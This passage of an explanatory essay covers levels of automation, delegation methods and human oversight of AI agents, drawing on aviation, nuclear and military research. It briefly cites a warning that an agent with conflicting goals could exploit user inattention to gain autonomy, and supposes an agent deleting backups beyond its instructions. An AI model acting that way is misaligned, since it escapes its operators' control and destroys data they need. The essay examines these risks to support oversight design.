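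But a domain is useful only if somebody notices when conditions have changed. "Freeways in the Bay Area" is easy to write down, but a construction crew can close a lane overnight, and at level 4 nobody in the car is responsible for noticing. Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after at least 13 had driven into freeway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026), and it later resumed freeway service. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Potter also notes that Waymo cites an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. That figure is compatible with the ban, because rare situations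 hardly affect an average over all of a fleet's miles.

An operator could also set a domain for the database agent, such as databases on the test server that have a named owner and that nobody has opened for 180 days. If a colleague copied real customer records onto that server last year, the agent is working in conditions the operator did not foresee, and it will treat those records as test data unless it looks at the contents.

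### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues based their 2025 scale for AI agents on the role of the user, meaning whoever makes the request. Each role needs different controls, so a developer who picks a role also has to build the controls for it.

| Level and role | What the agent does | Controls for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on demand while the user plans and decides | A way to call on the agent, full control of the workflow, and approval of anything the agent suggests |
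| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user | Direct editing of the plan, a view of the agent's progress, and a way to take over its work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Messages and comments, a pause button, and requests for changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | A list of actions that need approval, a way to approve or reject them, and a way to supply passwords |
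| 5. Observer | Does everything alone | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. When it reaches the written report, the agent might ask an operator acting as a consultant what to include. If the operator is an approver, the agent would choose a format itself and ask only for confirmation. A consultant may be unable to edit the agent's work directly or take it over, so an operator who moves from collaborator to consultant loses a control they might badly want once something goes wrong.

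They match the level to the task rather than treating the highest level as the goal. The lowest level suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role suits tasks with many small decisions, provided the user does not start approving everything without reading it. They see a case for level 5 when the agent works in a closed environment, or when the material is so complicated that a person's involvement would introduce errors.

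They propose enforcing a level with an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so it is a little like a level and a domain combined. A developer who added a tool that can change a database, for example, would have to renew the certificate, because the agent would face new situations in which it may need approval.

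The test Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning levels is less convincing, because it largely measures capability, which they otherwise keep separate from autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds human involvement until the agent reaches a set standard. Agents that need less help get a higher level. A strong model could pass without help and count as level 5 even if its developer had designed it to consult the user at every step.

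### One agent on three scales

The example of the test databases shows how much the choice of scale matters. The table classifies three versions of the agent. All three search the server and work out which databases are unused, but differ in what happens next.

| Version | 1978 scale | 2000 model | 2025 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a list and deletes what the operator approves | Level 5 of 10 | Very high for acquisition, analysis and implementation; medium for decision | Approver (level 4 of 5) |
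| Sends a list and deletes everything on it after 24 hours unless the operator objects | Level 6 of 10 | The same, but higher for decision | Between approver and observer |
| Deletes, then reports | Level 7 of 10 | Very high at all four stages | Observer, or approver if it stops for obstacles such as a missing password |

The version that waits for approval is in the middle of the 1978 scale but near the top of the 2025 one. Both placements are right because the 1978 scale ranks the agent by who decides on each deletion (the operator), while the 2025 scale, by Feng and colleagues, ranks it by how much of the whole job it does without involving the user (nearly all of it).

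The 2000 model also shows, as the other two scales do not, that the agent decides what goes on the list the operator approves. If the agent wrongly marks a busy database as unused, the operator sees only a plausible name among 60 others. An operator who wants more control over the deletions may need to lower the level of automation in the analysis, for example by asking to see the evidence, since another approval button would add little.

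Other disagreements come from gaps in the scales. The 2025 scheme has no obvious role for an operator whose silence counts as consent. It could also class both the first and third versions as "approver" if the third stops for missing passwords, although only the first gives the operator a chance to save a database. The 1978 scale does not distinguish an agent that only asks for approval from one that first discusses what "old" should mean.

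*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) explains why using a single number causes these problems. A machine has more autonomy if it receives a more abstract task, has more authority to act without approval, or controls more resources. In Miller's example of a subordinate arranging a trip, "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more open than an instruction to book a nonstop flight on a particular website. The subordinate also has more autonomy if nobody has to approve each booking, or if the spending limit is $5,000 instead of $100. The 1978 scale covers only authority, so an agent at level 5 could have permission to propose three deletions or three thousand.

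Miller distinguishes seven degrees of authority: full, inform, override, approval, recommend, monitor and none. A supervisor can give a different one for each part of a task. For the databases, the operator could write:

- Search the test server: full authority.
- Judge which databases are unused: inform, with the evidence for each.
- Switch databases off: override, with 24 hours to object.
- Delete them permanently after 90 days: approval, for at most 20 databases a week.

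This takes four lines instead of one number, but it makes clear to both the agent and the operator who decides what. Miller warns that "override" is only as useful as the supervisor's chance to step in, since people may not react in time. For example, 24 hours' notice gives little protection if the agent sends it on a Friday evening.

### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive automation

The right level of automation can change during the work. The designer sets the level once in fixed automation, the operator changes it in adaptable automation, and the machine changes it in adaptive automation. Some researchers use "adaptive" for the last two.

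A fixed level of control is easy to learn and test. The operator always knows whether the system will treat silence as approval or refusal, and an outside body can certify the arrangement. But the same rule applies to easy and hard cases. If approving a deletion takes 20 seconds, approving the deletion of 60 empty practice databases one by one takes 20 minutes, and may leave the operator less attentive when reviewing the one deletion that matters.

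Adaptable automation lets operators use what they know about the situation. An operator who knows that auditors are visiting this week, for example, can ask the agent to stop deleting until they have left. Miller's Playbook system works this way. Its name comes from sport, where a team can carry out a complicated manoeuvre when someone calls the play's short name. An operator can order the play "Overfly target" and leave the aircraft, route and photographs to the software, or specify one waypoint at a time. However, changing the level of automation takes work, and operators may most need to change it when they have the least time.

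Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, tested a related idea with two interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the system proposes tasks and a person selects among them. In the other, the system acts on goals and the person can intervene only afterwards. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that became steadily more urgent, and neither design was clearly better throughout. A third design then combined the two. Its system does most of the observing and interpreting, proposes ranked actions, and carries out routine manoeuvres on its own, but needs approval for safety-critical actions. Two more experts also preferred different levels of automation at different stages. With only four experts, the study is mainly useful as an example of how Parasuraman and colleagues' stages might work in practice.

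In the mixed design, operators can set the execution mode before a mission and lock critical tasks to human approval so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution later. However, this lock doesn't guarantee explicit approval, because the system may also carry out a "human-approved" action when a visible countdown runs out. Silence then counts as approval, which is level 6 on the 1978 scale rather than level 5. Van Tuijn and colleagues also warn of mode confusion, in which operators misunderstand who is in control because the arrangement can change.

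Adaptive automation suits busy operators because it can take over more of the work, without being asked, when it detects that the operator is overloaded or performing badly. It can also return work in quiet periods, which might keep people alert and preserve their skills. But it has to measure workload or performance correctly, and mode confusion is more likely when the operator did not make the change. In its design standard, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives two general reasons for keeping the user in command: the user is ultimately responsible for the task, and automation can fail. Both reasons are especially strong when a machine can extend its own authority. Feng and colleagues also warn that an AI agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gain more autonomy step by step.

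A reasonable compromise is to let the machine reduce its own authority but not increase it. The database agent could normally work at level 6, with a day for the operator to object, and drop to level 5 on its own when it finds a database with no recorded owner. Only the operator could restore level 6. An unnecessary drop would then lead, at worst, to an extra request for approval, but if the agent drops too often, the operator will learn to approve without looking.

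## Whether levels of automation predict how people perform

A scale of automation is most useful to a designer if it predicts how a machine will affect the people who work with it. The usual prediction is that as a machine takes over more of a task, routine work goes better and the operator has less to do, but the operator also knows less about what is going on and copes worse when the machine fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If the prediction holds, an operator who moves the database agent from level 5 to level 7 should expect the clean-up to go faster on most days, but recovery to take longer when the agent makes a serious mistake.

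### The trade-off in the laboratory

Kaber, Onal and Endsley's 2000 experiment with a telerobot, a robot controlled from a distance, broadly fits the prediction. With more automation, people tended to do the routine task better and report less workload. But they also tended to have lower situation awareness and to do worse when the automation failed and they had to take over manually.

Some other experiments found no trade-off, and one suggested that a medium level was best. The best-known attempt to combine the results is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two "degrees of automation". A system has a higher degree if it has a higher level within a stage of the task, automates a later stage, or both. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

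Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis worked with rankings:

1. Rank the versions of the system in each experiment from the least automation to the most.
2. Rank them again by how well people performed, giving two versions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.
3. Calculate how well the two rankings agree, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no relationship.
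4. Average the correlations across experiments and test whether the average differs from zero.

Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and people do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which are tied. Of the three pairs, two are in the same order when ranked by automation and by performance, and one is tied. With the adjustment for ties, tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau measures only how consistently the two rankings agree, so it would be 0.82 whether the best version saved people two seconds or two hours.

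| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Experiments that fit the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 |
| Performance after taking over by hand | 9 | −0.34 | 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but only the benefit to routine work is convincing. The meta-analysis used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction. Even so, workload narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.056) and awareness narrowly passed it (p = 0.049). With the more common two-sided test, awareness and performance after a takeover would also have missed it. The meta-analysis described its results as confirming the lumberjack effect "fairly conclusively", which is too strong for the other three results.

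Its most quoted finding is that the trade-off becomes steep when automation goes from only gathering or analysing information to also helping to choose an action. Across six experiments that compared the two, the average for routine performance rose to 0.68 and the average for performance after taking over fell to −0.90. For the database agent, the boundary would lie between showing when somebody last used each database and picking the ones to delete. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. But only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after taking over, so the −0.90 is an average of two numbers and justifies little more than caution at that boundary.

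### Experts in realistic settings

Kaber himself doubted how well the levels predicted performance, and argued in a position paper that researchers should describe each level in finer detail. In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning replied, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that more detail would not solve the problem. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students. They put those four in a table with their own study, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full control-room simulator. The table below gives their tau values for three of the measures. A dash means there is no value.

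| Participants and task | Routine performance | After taking over by hand | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing uncrewed aircraft (2009) | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel supervising several uncrewed aircraft (2007) | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers (2005) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft (2001) | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 1 |

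The lumberjack effect predicts positive numbers in the first column and negative numbers in the other two. Of the ten values, one has the predicted sign, two have the wrong sign and seven are zero. The omitted measures of workload and secondary tasks were all zero where they existed. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the predictions in complex work, though they accepted that the levels might still be useful for designing simple work.

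That conclusion is fair, but the table is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks. A zero means that a study found no significant difference, which is a common result with few participants. The 2009 study had six, and the 2007 study had three for each level of automation. The column that matters most for safety, performance after a takeover, has a single entry. The meta-analysis cites the pilots' study as an example of the full trade-off, with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance when the automation failed. The table leaves out the worse performance, probably because the meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns in that column, and not cases in which the automation gave bad advice.

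The full nuclear study appeared two years later in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Eight crews worked through plant procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning report that situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction, and that the expected effects on workload and on how crews handled failures did not appear.

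Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The procedure system kept working, so the study did not test what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The awareness questionnaire asked operators which measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
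- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

The last objection also points to a problem in the earlier table, which has a zero for the nuclear operators' routine performance. If the study didn't measure routine performance, that zero belongs in another column or should be left out.

Jamieson and Skraaning's own slides support the third objection. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) show that as the degree of automation increased, operators reported substantially more difficulty in following the procedures and substantially worse cooperation with the automation. They label the first effect as support for the lumberjack model. Experienced operators may notice that they are losing touch with a process before their performance suffers, or they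 may simply dislike the software, and a study of eight crews is too small to tell which.

The first objection is weaker in practice than in theory. Wickens and colleagues are right that the study did not test a failure of the automation, but operators of real plants also have to deal with equipment faults, such as broken valves, while their software works correctly. Designers would like to know whether more automation makes that harder, and in this study it apparently did not.

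Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed an earlier procedure experiment, run in another simulator. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. It is unclear whether the participants were experts, because one slide describes them as mostly engineers while a later table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. Tao (2021) tested emergency procedures for a nuclear power plant and found much of the predicted pattern. At a high level of automation, performance was good and workload was lower, but awareness was reduced. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, reproduced some of the laboratory results with expert participants and three realistic levels of automation.

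Research on driving suggests that results differ so much partly because people working at the same level of automation can spend their time differently. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers' awareness deteriorated, compared with driving by hand, if they were doing something else at the same time. A highly automated car allows drivers to do something else but doesn't require it. Similarly, while an agent runs for an hour, one operator might read its log and another might attend a meeting.

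The evidence does not show whether experts face the same trade-off as students. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. Designers can reasonably expect more automation to help with routine work. They should treat worse performance during failures as a serious possibility and test for it, because they can't determine the size of the effect from the level of automation alone.

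### Trouble with assigning a level

Even a reliable prediction is useless to someone who can't tell what level a system is at, and this was a practical problem in aviation. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which studied how airline crews use the systems that control an aircraft's path, found that several airlines had first written policies that defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy. After some experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off separately, in many combinations, and it is not obvious whether an autopilot without an automatic throttle is more automated than an automatic throttle without an autopilot. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

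Oil drilling engineers had a similar reaction. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop where a speaker went through two of the ten-level scales and asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

In a reanalysis of a nuclear experiment from 1998, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce how two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. They worked from records of what the automatic devices had done. They counted how many devices were active and for how long, subtracted the work people did by hand, and tried the kinds of device separately and together. None of the resulting formulas matched the experts' classification, and by choosing among them, they could justify almost any level for a scenario.

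*Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022) explains why this happens. Kaliardos works at the FAA, which examines potentially hundreds of functions when it approves an aircraft and does not use levels to do so, because they hide the detail that matters. Even the SAE levels for cars hide a lot of detail. A car has to control its speed, steer, and respond to objects and events, both normally and after something has gone wrong, which makes six functions. Separating each function from judging whether conditions are suitable for it gives 12, and separating decisions from actions gives 24. A person or a machine could perform each one, and SAE reduces all the combinations to six levels. Kaliardos accepts that this may be adequate for describing cars in general terms, which is what SAE intended.

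The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, criticized levels of autonomy for a different reason. In 2012 it recommended that the department stop using them because they drew designers' attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. This criticism is fair for the short version of the 1978 scale but less fair for the original table, which also set out the human's work.

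### Designing the interaction directly

Designers could instead start from how people and machines work together, if levels of automation leave that out. Coactive design, a method that Johnson and colleagues developed for robots, starts from how the person and the machine depend on each other. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber describes it as a way of using this interdependence to decide what to automate. The designer lists the parts of a task, asks who could do each part and who could help, and works out what that help would require. The requirements are that each party can observe the other's state and knowledge, predict its next actions, and direct it.

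A walking robot that has to cross rubble can calculate its footsteps much faster than a person can, but a person may be better at recognizing that a block is loose. The robot and the person can combine these abilities only if the design supports it.

| Requirement | Walking robot | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | The operator sees the terrain as the robot has mapped it | The operator sees the owner and date of last use that the agent found |
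| Predictable | The planned footsteps appear on the map before the robot moves | The agent lists the deletions in order before it starts |
| Directable | The operator can move one footstep off the loose block and keep the others | The operator can remove one database from the list and keep the others |

On the 1978 scale, a robot that proposes footsteps and waits for approval is at level 5 whether or not the operator can adjust individual footsteps. But that ability makes a large difference in practice. An operator who spots a loose block but can only approve or reject the plan has to reject all of it and hope the next one avoids the block. After a few rejections, many people would drive the robot by hand or approve a plan they don't like.

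Coactive design gives designers more guidance than a level does about what to build, but it does not predict how well people will perform with the result, and some of its assumptions need testing. Making the machine's workings visible is an obvious way to meet its first requirement, but Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this does not always help. Showing operators what the automation was doing had benefits when it controlled individual components of a plant, but not when it executed whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

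The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also objects to the single scale of the 1978 levels, which implies that a person must lose control as a machine gains it. In 2020 he proposed treating human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions, so that a design can have a lot of both. For instance, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer frames the picture, can change the settings and decides when to press the button. An airbag has a lot of automation and no human control, because nobody could react in time to operate it.

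This correction is useful for a whole job, which contains many decisions. The old trade-off still applies to one decision at one moment, because the agent either deletes "temp2" without waiting or waits for the operator. The two dimensions can both be high because a designer can put control elsewhere, in a preview beforehand or a way to undo the deletion afterwards. The operator's attention also limits how much control they really have. An agent that offers 40 adjustable settings for each of 60 databases gives its operator 2,400 choices, most of which the operator will never look at.

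### The defence of levels

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argued for keeping the levels because they are handy and because human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model with little predictive value cannot be very handy, and that the lack of a replacement does not make a poor theory true. They are right about the theory, but an engineer who has to choose a design now needs some way to lay out the options, and a rough list of arrangements can help with that even if it predicts nothing.

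By 2019 Kaber was recommending a similar approach, which gives the scales a more modest but more defensible role than their supporters once hoped for. Designers would use the original levels at the concept stage to identify which divisions of work are feasible and make a first guess at the consequences. They would then use other methods, including coactive design, to work out the details and test prototypes.

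Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that both simplifying and elaborating the model can answer some of Kaber's concerns. A simple version can give usable advice. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended high levels of automation for decisions that involve little uncertainty or risk. For riskier decisions, it recommended that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option, unless designers take steps to prevent the loss of vigilance, awareness and skill. Air traffic engineers could follow this rule without knowing the exact shape of the trade-off. They only had to agree on whether the computer suggests an action or takes it, which is much easier than rating a whole control room on a ten-level scale.

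### Which objections apply to AI agents

It is just as hard to assign a level to an AI agent. Suppose the database agent makes 400 tool calls to inspect the server, none of which need approval, and then 60 deletions, all of which do. It acts without approval in 87% of its calls but in none of its deletions. A developer could use the first number to call the agent highly autonomous or the second to call it tightly controlled, much as the nuclear scenarios could be given almost any level. Anyone who states an agent's level should therefore specify which actions it covers.

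The Defense Science Board's complaint applies less to Feng and colleagues' five levels, which are based on the user's role. But their scale doesn't require the user's controls to be good. An approver who can only accept or reject a list of 60 databases has the same role as one who can edit the list and see the evidence.

If a company uses a level to limit an agent's authority ("this agent may not delete anything without approval"), the limit can work without any theory of human performance, provided the harness enforces it. The doubts about prediction matter when the company infers from the level that the approver will catch mistakes. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis involved agents built on language models, and the breakdowns they measured are a poor guide to how such agents fail. When automation breaks down completely, the operator has to take over, but an agent that misjudges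 a database keeps working. The pilots who received bad advice about ice are a closer comparison.

Developers can test this more directly than nuclear plant designers can, because test servers are easy to copy. They could put one busy database on a list of 60, ask operators to review the list, and count how many notice it. Repeating the test with the evidence shown beside each name, or with a list of only ten, would show whether those changes help while the agent stays at level 5.

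## Stating the task so that the machine can act on it

An operator who has decided what to delegate and how much control to keep still has to put the task into a form the machine can use. Sheridan and Hennessy called this role teaching. An operator could communicate the same job by asking the database agent to cut the storage bill, giving it a list of steps, or showing it which databases a colleague deleted last year. The choice affects how much the agent has to work out for itself and what counts as having done the job.

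### Five ways to give an instruction

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five methods of delegation for uncrewed military vehicles, each of which gives the machine a different duty. The right-hand column applies them to the test databases.

| Method | The machine's duty | With the test databases |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: a state of the world to bring about | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | "Get the test server's storage bill below $500 a month." |
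| Plan: a series of actions | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | "List the databases, switch off those that nobody has opened for 180 days, and delete them 90 days later." |
| Constraint: an action or state to avoid | Avoid it, or report that it can't | "Don't delete anything that contains customer records." |
| Stipulation: an action or state to include | Do or achieve it, or report that it can't | "Back up each database before you delete it." |
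| Policy: how good or bad various outcomes are | Get the most value | "Losing a database that someone needs is 500 times as bad as paying to keep one for another month." |

Goals and plans fail in different ways. An agent that follows the plan has done what was asked, even if the bill hardly changes. An agent given only the goal may also delete old backups, since that lowers the bill. The operator can forbid this with a constraint, but only if they think of it. Miller therefore treats the five methods as ones to combine, for example "Get the bill below $500, but leave the backups alone and don't delete anything that contains customer records."

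The duty to report is easy to overlook. If the agent deletes every unused database and the bill is still $600, it should report this instead of looking for more to delete. Miller lists no such duty for a policy, probably because some option always has the highest value. An agent that only compares values may therefore continue when the operator would want it to stop.

A policy is most useful when operators give instructions long in advance, for situations they can't list. Miller helped develop one for allocating capacity on a battlefield communications network. A commander writes statements that each assign an importance to a type of request. Weather information might get 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if a reconnaissance unit wants it from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software uses the first statement that matches, so the specific ones have to come before the general ones.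 Otherwise, every request for weather information would get 0.2.

Commanders also have superiors, whose policies may differ. In one of Miller's examples, a commander gives a request an importance of 0.9. The next commander up gives it 0.5, which replaces the 0.9, and the commander above that gives it 0.7. The software averages the 0.5 and the 0.7 to get 0.6.

Suppose that under the policy in the table, an agent loses one point for each month it keeps a database and 500 points for deleting one that somebody needs, and nobody will review the decision for a year. Keeping the database loses 12 points, so deleting it is better if the chance that somebody needs it is below 12 ÷ 500, or 2.4%. The rule is precise, but the agent has to estimate that chance, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident. An agent that estimates the chance at 1% when it is really 5% will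 delete databases it should keep, even if it follows the policy exactly.

### A shared model of the task

The five methods work only if the terms used refer to the same things for the supervisor and the machine. Miller and Parasuraman argued in 2007 that delegation therefore requires the two to share a hierarchical task model. The model is a tree in which each task branches into subtasks, down to actions the machine can carry out directly. Some subtasks are compulsory, some are optional, and some are alternatives to each other.

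*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a ground attack by uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft must fly in, starting with take-off, then attack the target and fly out. They may also suppress the enemy's air defences, for which the model includes three methods. Some tasks have blanks to fill in, such as the location of the target.

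The shared tree lets the operator give orders at any level, and the machine can use the same terms to report how it will carry out the task.

Operators should fill in the tree only down to the level where they want to make choices, and the software usually continues several levels further down. Miller and colleagues point out that a complete flight plan would include entries such as setting the wing flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, and would be wrong long before takeoff.

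A task tree for "clean up the test server" might contain five subtasks: find the unused databases, notify their owners, switch the databases off, wait 90 days and delete them. Suppose the operator assumes that cleaning up includes notifying the owners, but the agent deletes the databases as soon as it finds them. Both interpretations fit the instruction, so the operator might not discover the difference until a colleague complains.

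### How Playbook works

Playbook, which lets an operator call a named play, is built around such a tree. Miller describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator works through these steps:

1. Choose a play. The prototype offers three types of mission, including "Airfield Denial".
2. Fill in the details that the play requires. For Airfield Denial, these are a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the operator can mark on a map.
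3. Choose the aircraft, or leave the choice to the planning software.
4. Adjust the subtasks as much or as little as necessary. The operator can open the one for flying in, for example, and decide whether the aircraft should travel in formation or spread out.
5. Press "Finish Plan". The planning software fills in everything the operator left open, or reports that no plan is possible, for instance because the targets are too far away for the aircraft's fuel.
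6. Review the result and take back any choices that led to a bad plan. Other software then runs the accepted plan and makes small adjustments on the way.

An operator in a hurry can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, while one with more time or less trust can keep adding detail. The software can also grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible, so the operator wastes less effort on plans that can't work.

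A play gives the machine less freedom than a goal but more than a detailed plan. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, illustrates this with the "Hail Mary" pass in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws the ball to one of them. Many variations count as a Hail Mary, but running with the ball doesn't, even if it gains as much ground. The captain can call the play as it is, or narrow it by telling four players where to run.

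The prototype supported only plans and stipulations. The operator could not give it only a goal, or forbid the aircraft from flying through a particular valley, though Miller expected prohibitions to be fairly easy to add. He also warned that delegating to a badly trained or mismatched subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

Even a detailed play leaves out most of what people take for granted. A football captain, for example, doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents. Miller calls these unspoken rules and priorities a "backplane". Some machines have a small one, such as an uncrewed aircraft that flies to a set point when it loses its control signal. Miller wanted to extend this so that software would warn the pilot before starting a play that would leave an aircraft low on fuel. He accepted, though, that an operator's instructions and the machine's assumptions will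 sometimes combine in unexpected ways. Writing down every assumption would prevent this, but the instruction would become a program, and the operator would have to foresee every contingency.

### Testing plays on simulated robots

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook with a game called RoboFlag. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots and tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. They directed the robots with plays, with waypoints (positions the operator sets by hand), or with both.

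In the first experiment, the delegation interface increased the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. People did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight robots. A computer simulation of the operator's tasks closely reproduced the differences in workload.

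The second result makes sense, because plays are quick but coarse and waypoints help when no play fits. The third is more troubling for Playbook, which is meant to let one person direct many vehicles. A likely explanation is that choosing between ways of giving an order takes attention, and an operator with eight robots has little to spare. If so, operators will find a flexible interface hardest to use when they have the most robots to supervise.

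The researchers were cautious about these results. In a 2007 review, Parasuraman called the evidence preliminary and said much more work was needed to find out whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) considered the idea partly validated on a relatively simple task and wanted to test it in realistic military scenarios (*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*). A game also has a clear winner, which makes success easier to measure than in most real work.

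### Commander's intent

A play helps only if somebody has foreseen roughly what will happen. Armies often have to give orders for situations nobody has foreseen, and the US Army does this partly through "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. It leaves out most of the method so that subordinates can improvise when the plan no longer fits. The Army added the term to its doctrine in 1982, drawing on a nineteenth-century German practice. That practice relied heavily on trust and on senior officers knowing their subordinates well, which a written statement can't replace.

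In Miller's terms, the end state is a goal, and the purpose is the reason for it. The reason becomes useful when the goal turns out to be impossible or pointless. Suppose the operator wants no idle databases on the test server (the end state) so that costs fall before a budget review (the purpose). If the agent finds that the idle databases account for 1% of the bill, it can complete the task, but it should also report that removing them will barely reduce costs.

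Shattuck and Woods tested how well commanders in four active-duty US Army battalions communicated intent to the people who had to act on it. Each battalion's commander and staff had a week to write an order, including a statement of intent, and four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders based on it. Each company commander then faced two unexpected situations. In one, the company couldn't complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, it had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders first said what they expected each company commander to do, and afterwards judged the actual decisions.

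The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions (53%) matched their intent. But three of these matched only by luck, because the company commander had misunderstood the situation. In another three, the company commander chose a substantially different action that the battalion commander accepted as roughly right. The study's strictest count leaves out all six and gives 11 of 32, or 34%.

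The strictest count is a little harsh, because commander's intent is supposed to allow different methods, and a different action that satisfies the commander may well count as a success. Leaving out only the lucky matches gives 14 of 32, or 44%. With only 16 company commanders, none of these percentages is precise, but they are low for trained officers who had a written statement and a week to study it.

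The company commanders had worked for their battalion commander for between a week and 21 months, and the data showed no link between this time and how well they did. Those who matched their commander's intent referred to the written statement, while the others generally ignored it. Some stuck to their original mission even though events had made it the wrong one. In some cases, the company and battalion commanders used the same military term, such as "delay", with different meanings, a problem that a shared task model should prevent.

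Freedom to improvise also makes coordination harder. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades so much independence that one watched while two others fought for an objective. Agents working on the same server could have a similar problem if each knows only its own purpose. One told to save money might delete a database that another is using to test a repair.

### How the form of an instruction affects honesty

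Leaving the method open also lets operators ask for things they would be embarrassed to spell out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with dice. Participants saw the results of ten rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants, and those assigned to a machine could report the rolls themselves instead. About half did so, and the percentages for machines include only those who delegated.

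| How people reported the rolls | What they did | Honest, in both studies |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

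These percentages measure what people asked for, not how well the machine did it. Köbis and colleagues expected the differences between the three kinds of instruction. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" tells the machine to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the machine earns the money. The researchers had not expected explicit rules to produce much more cheating than reporting in person.

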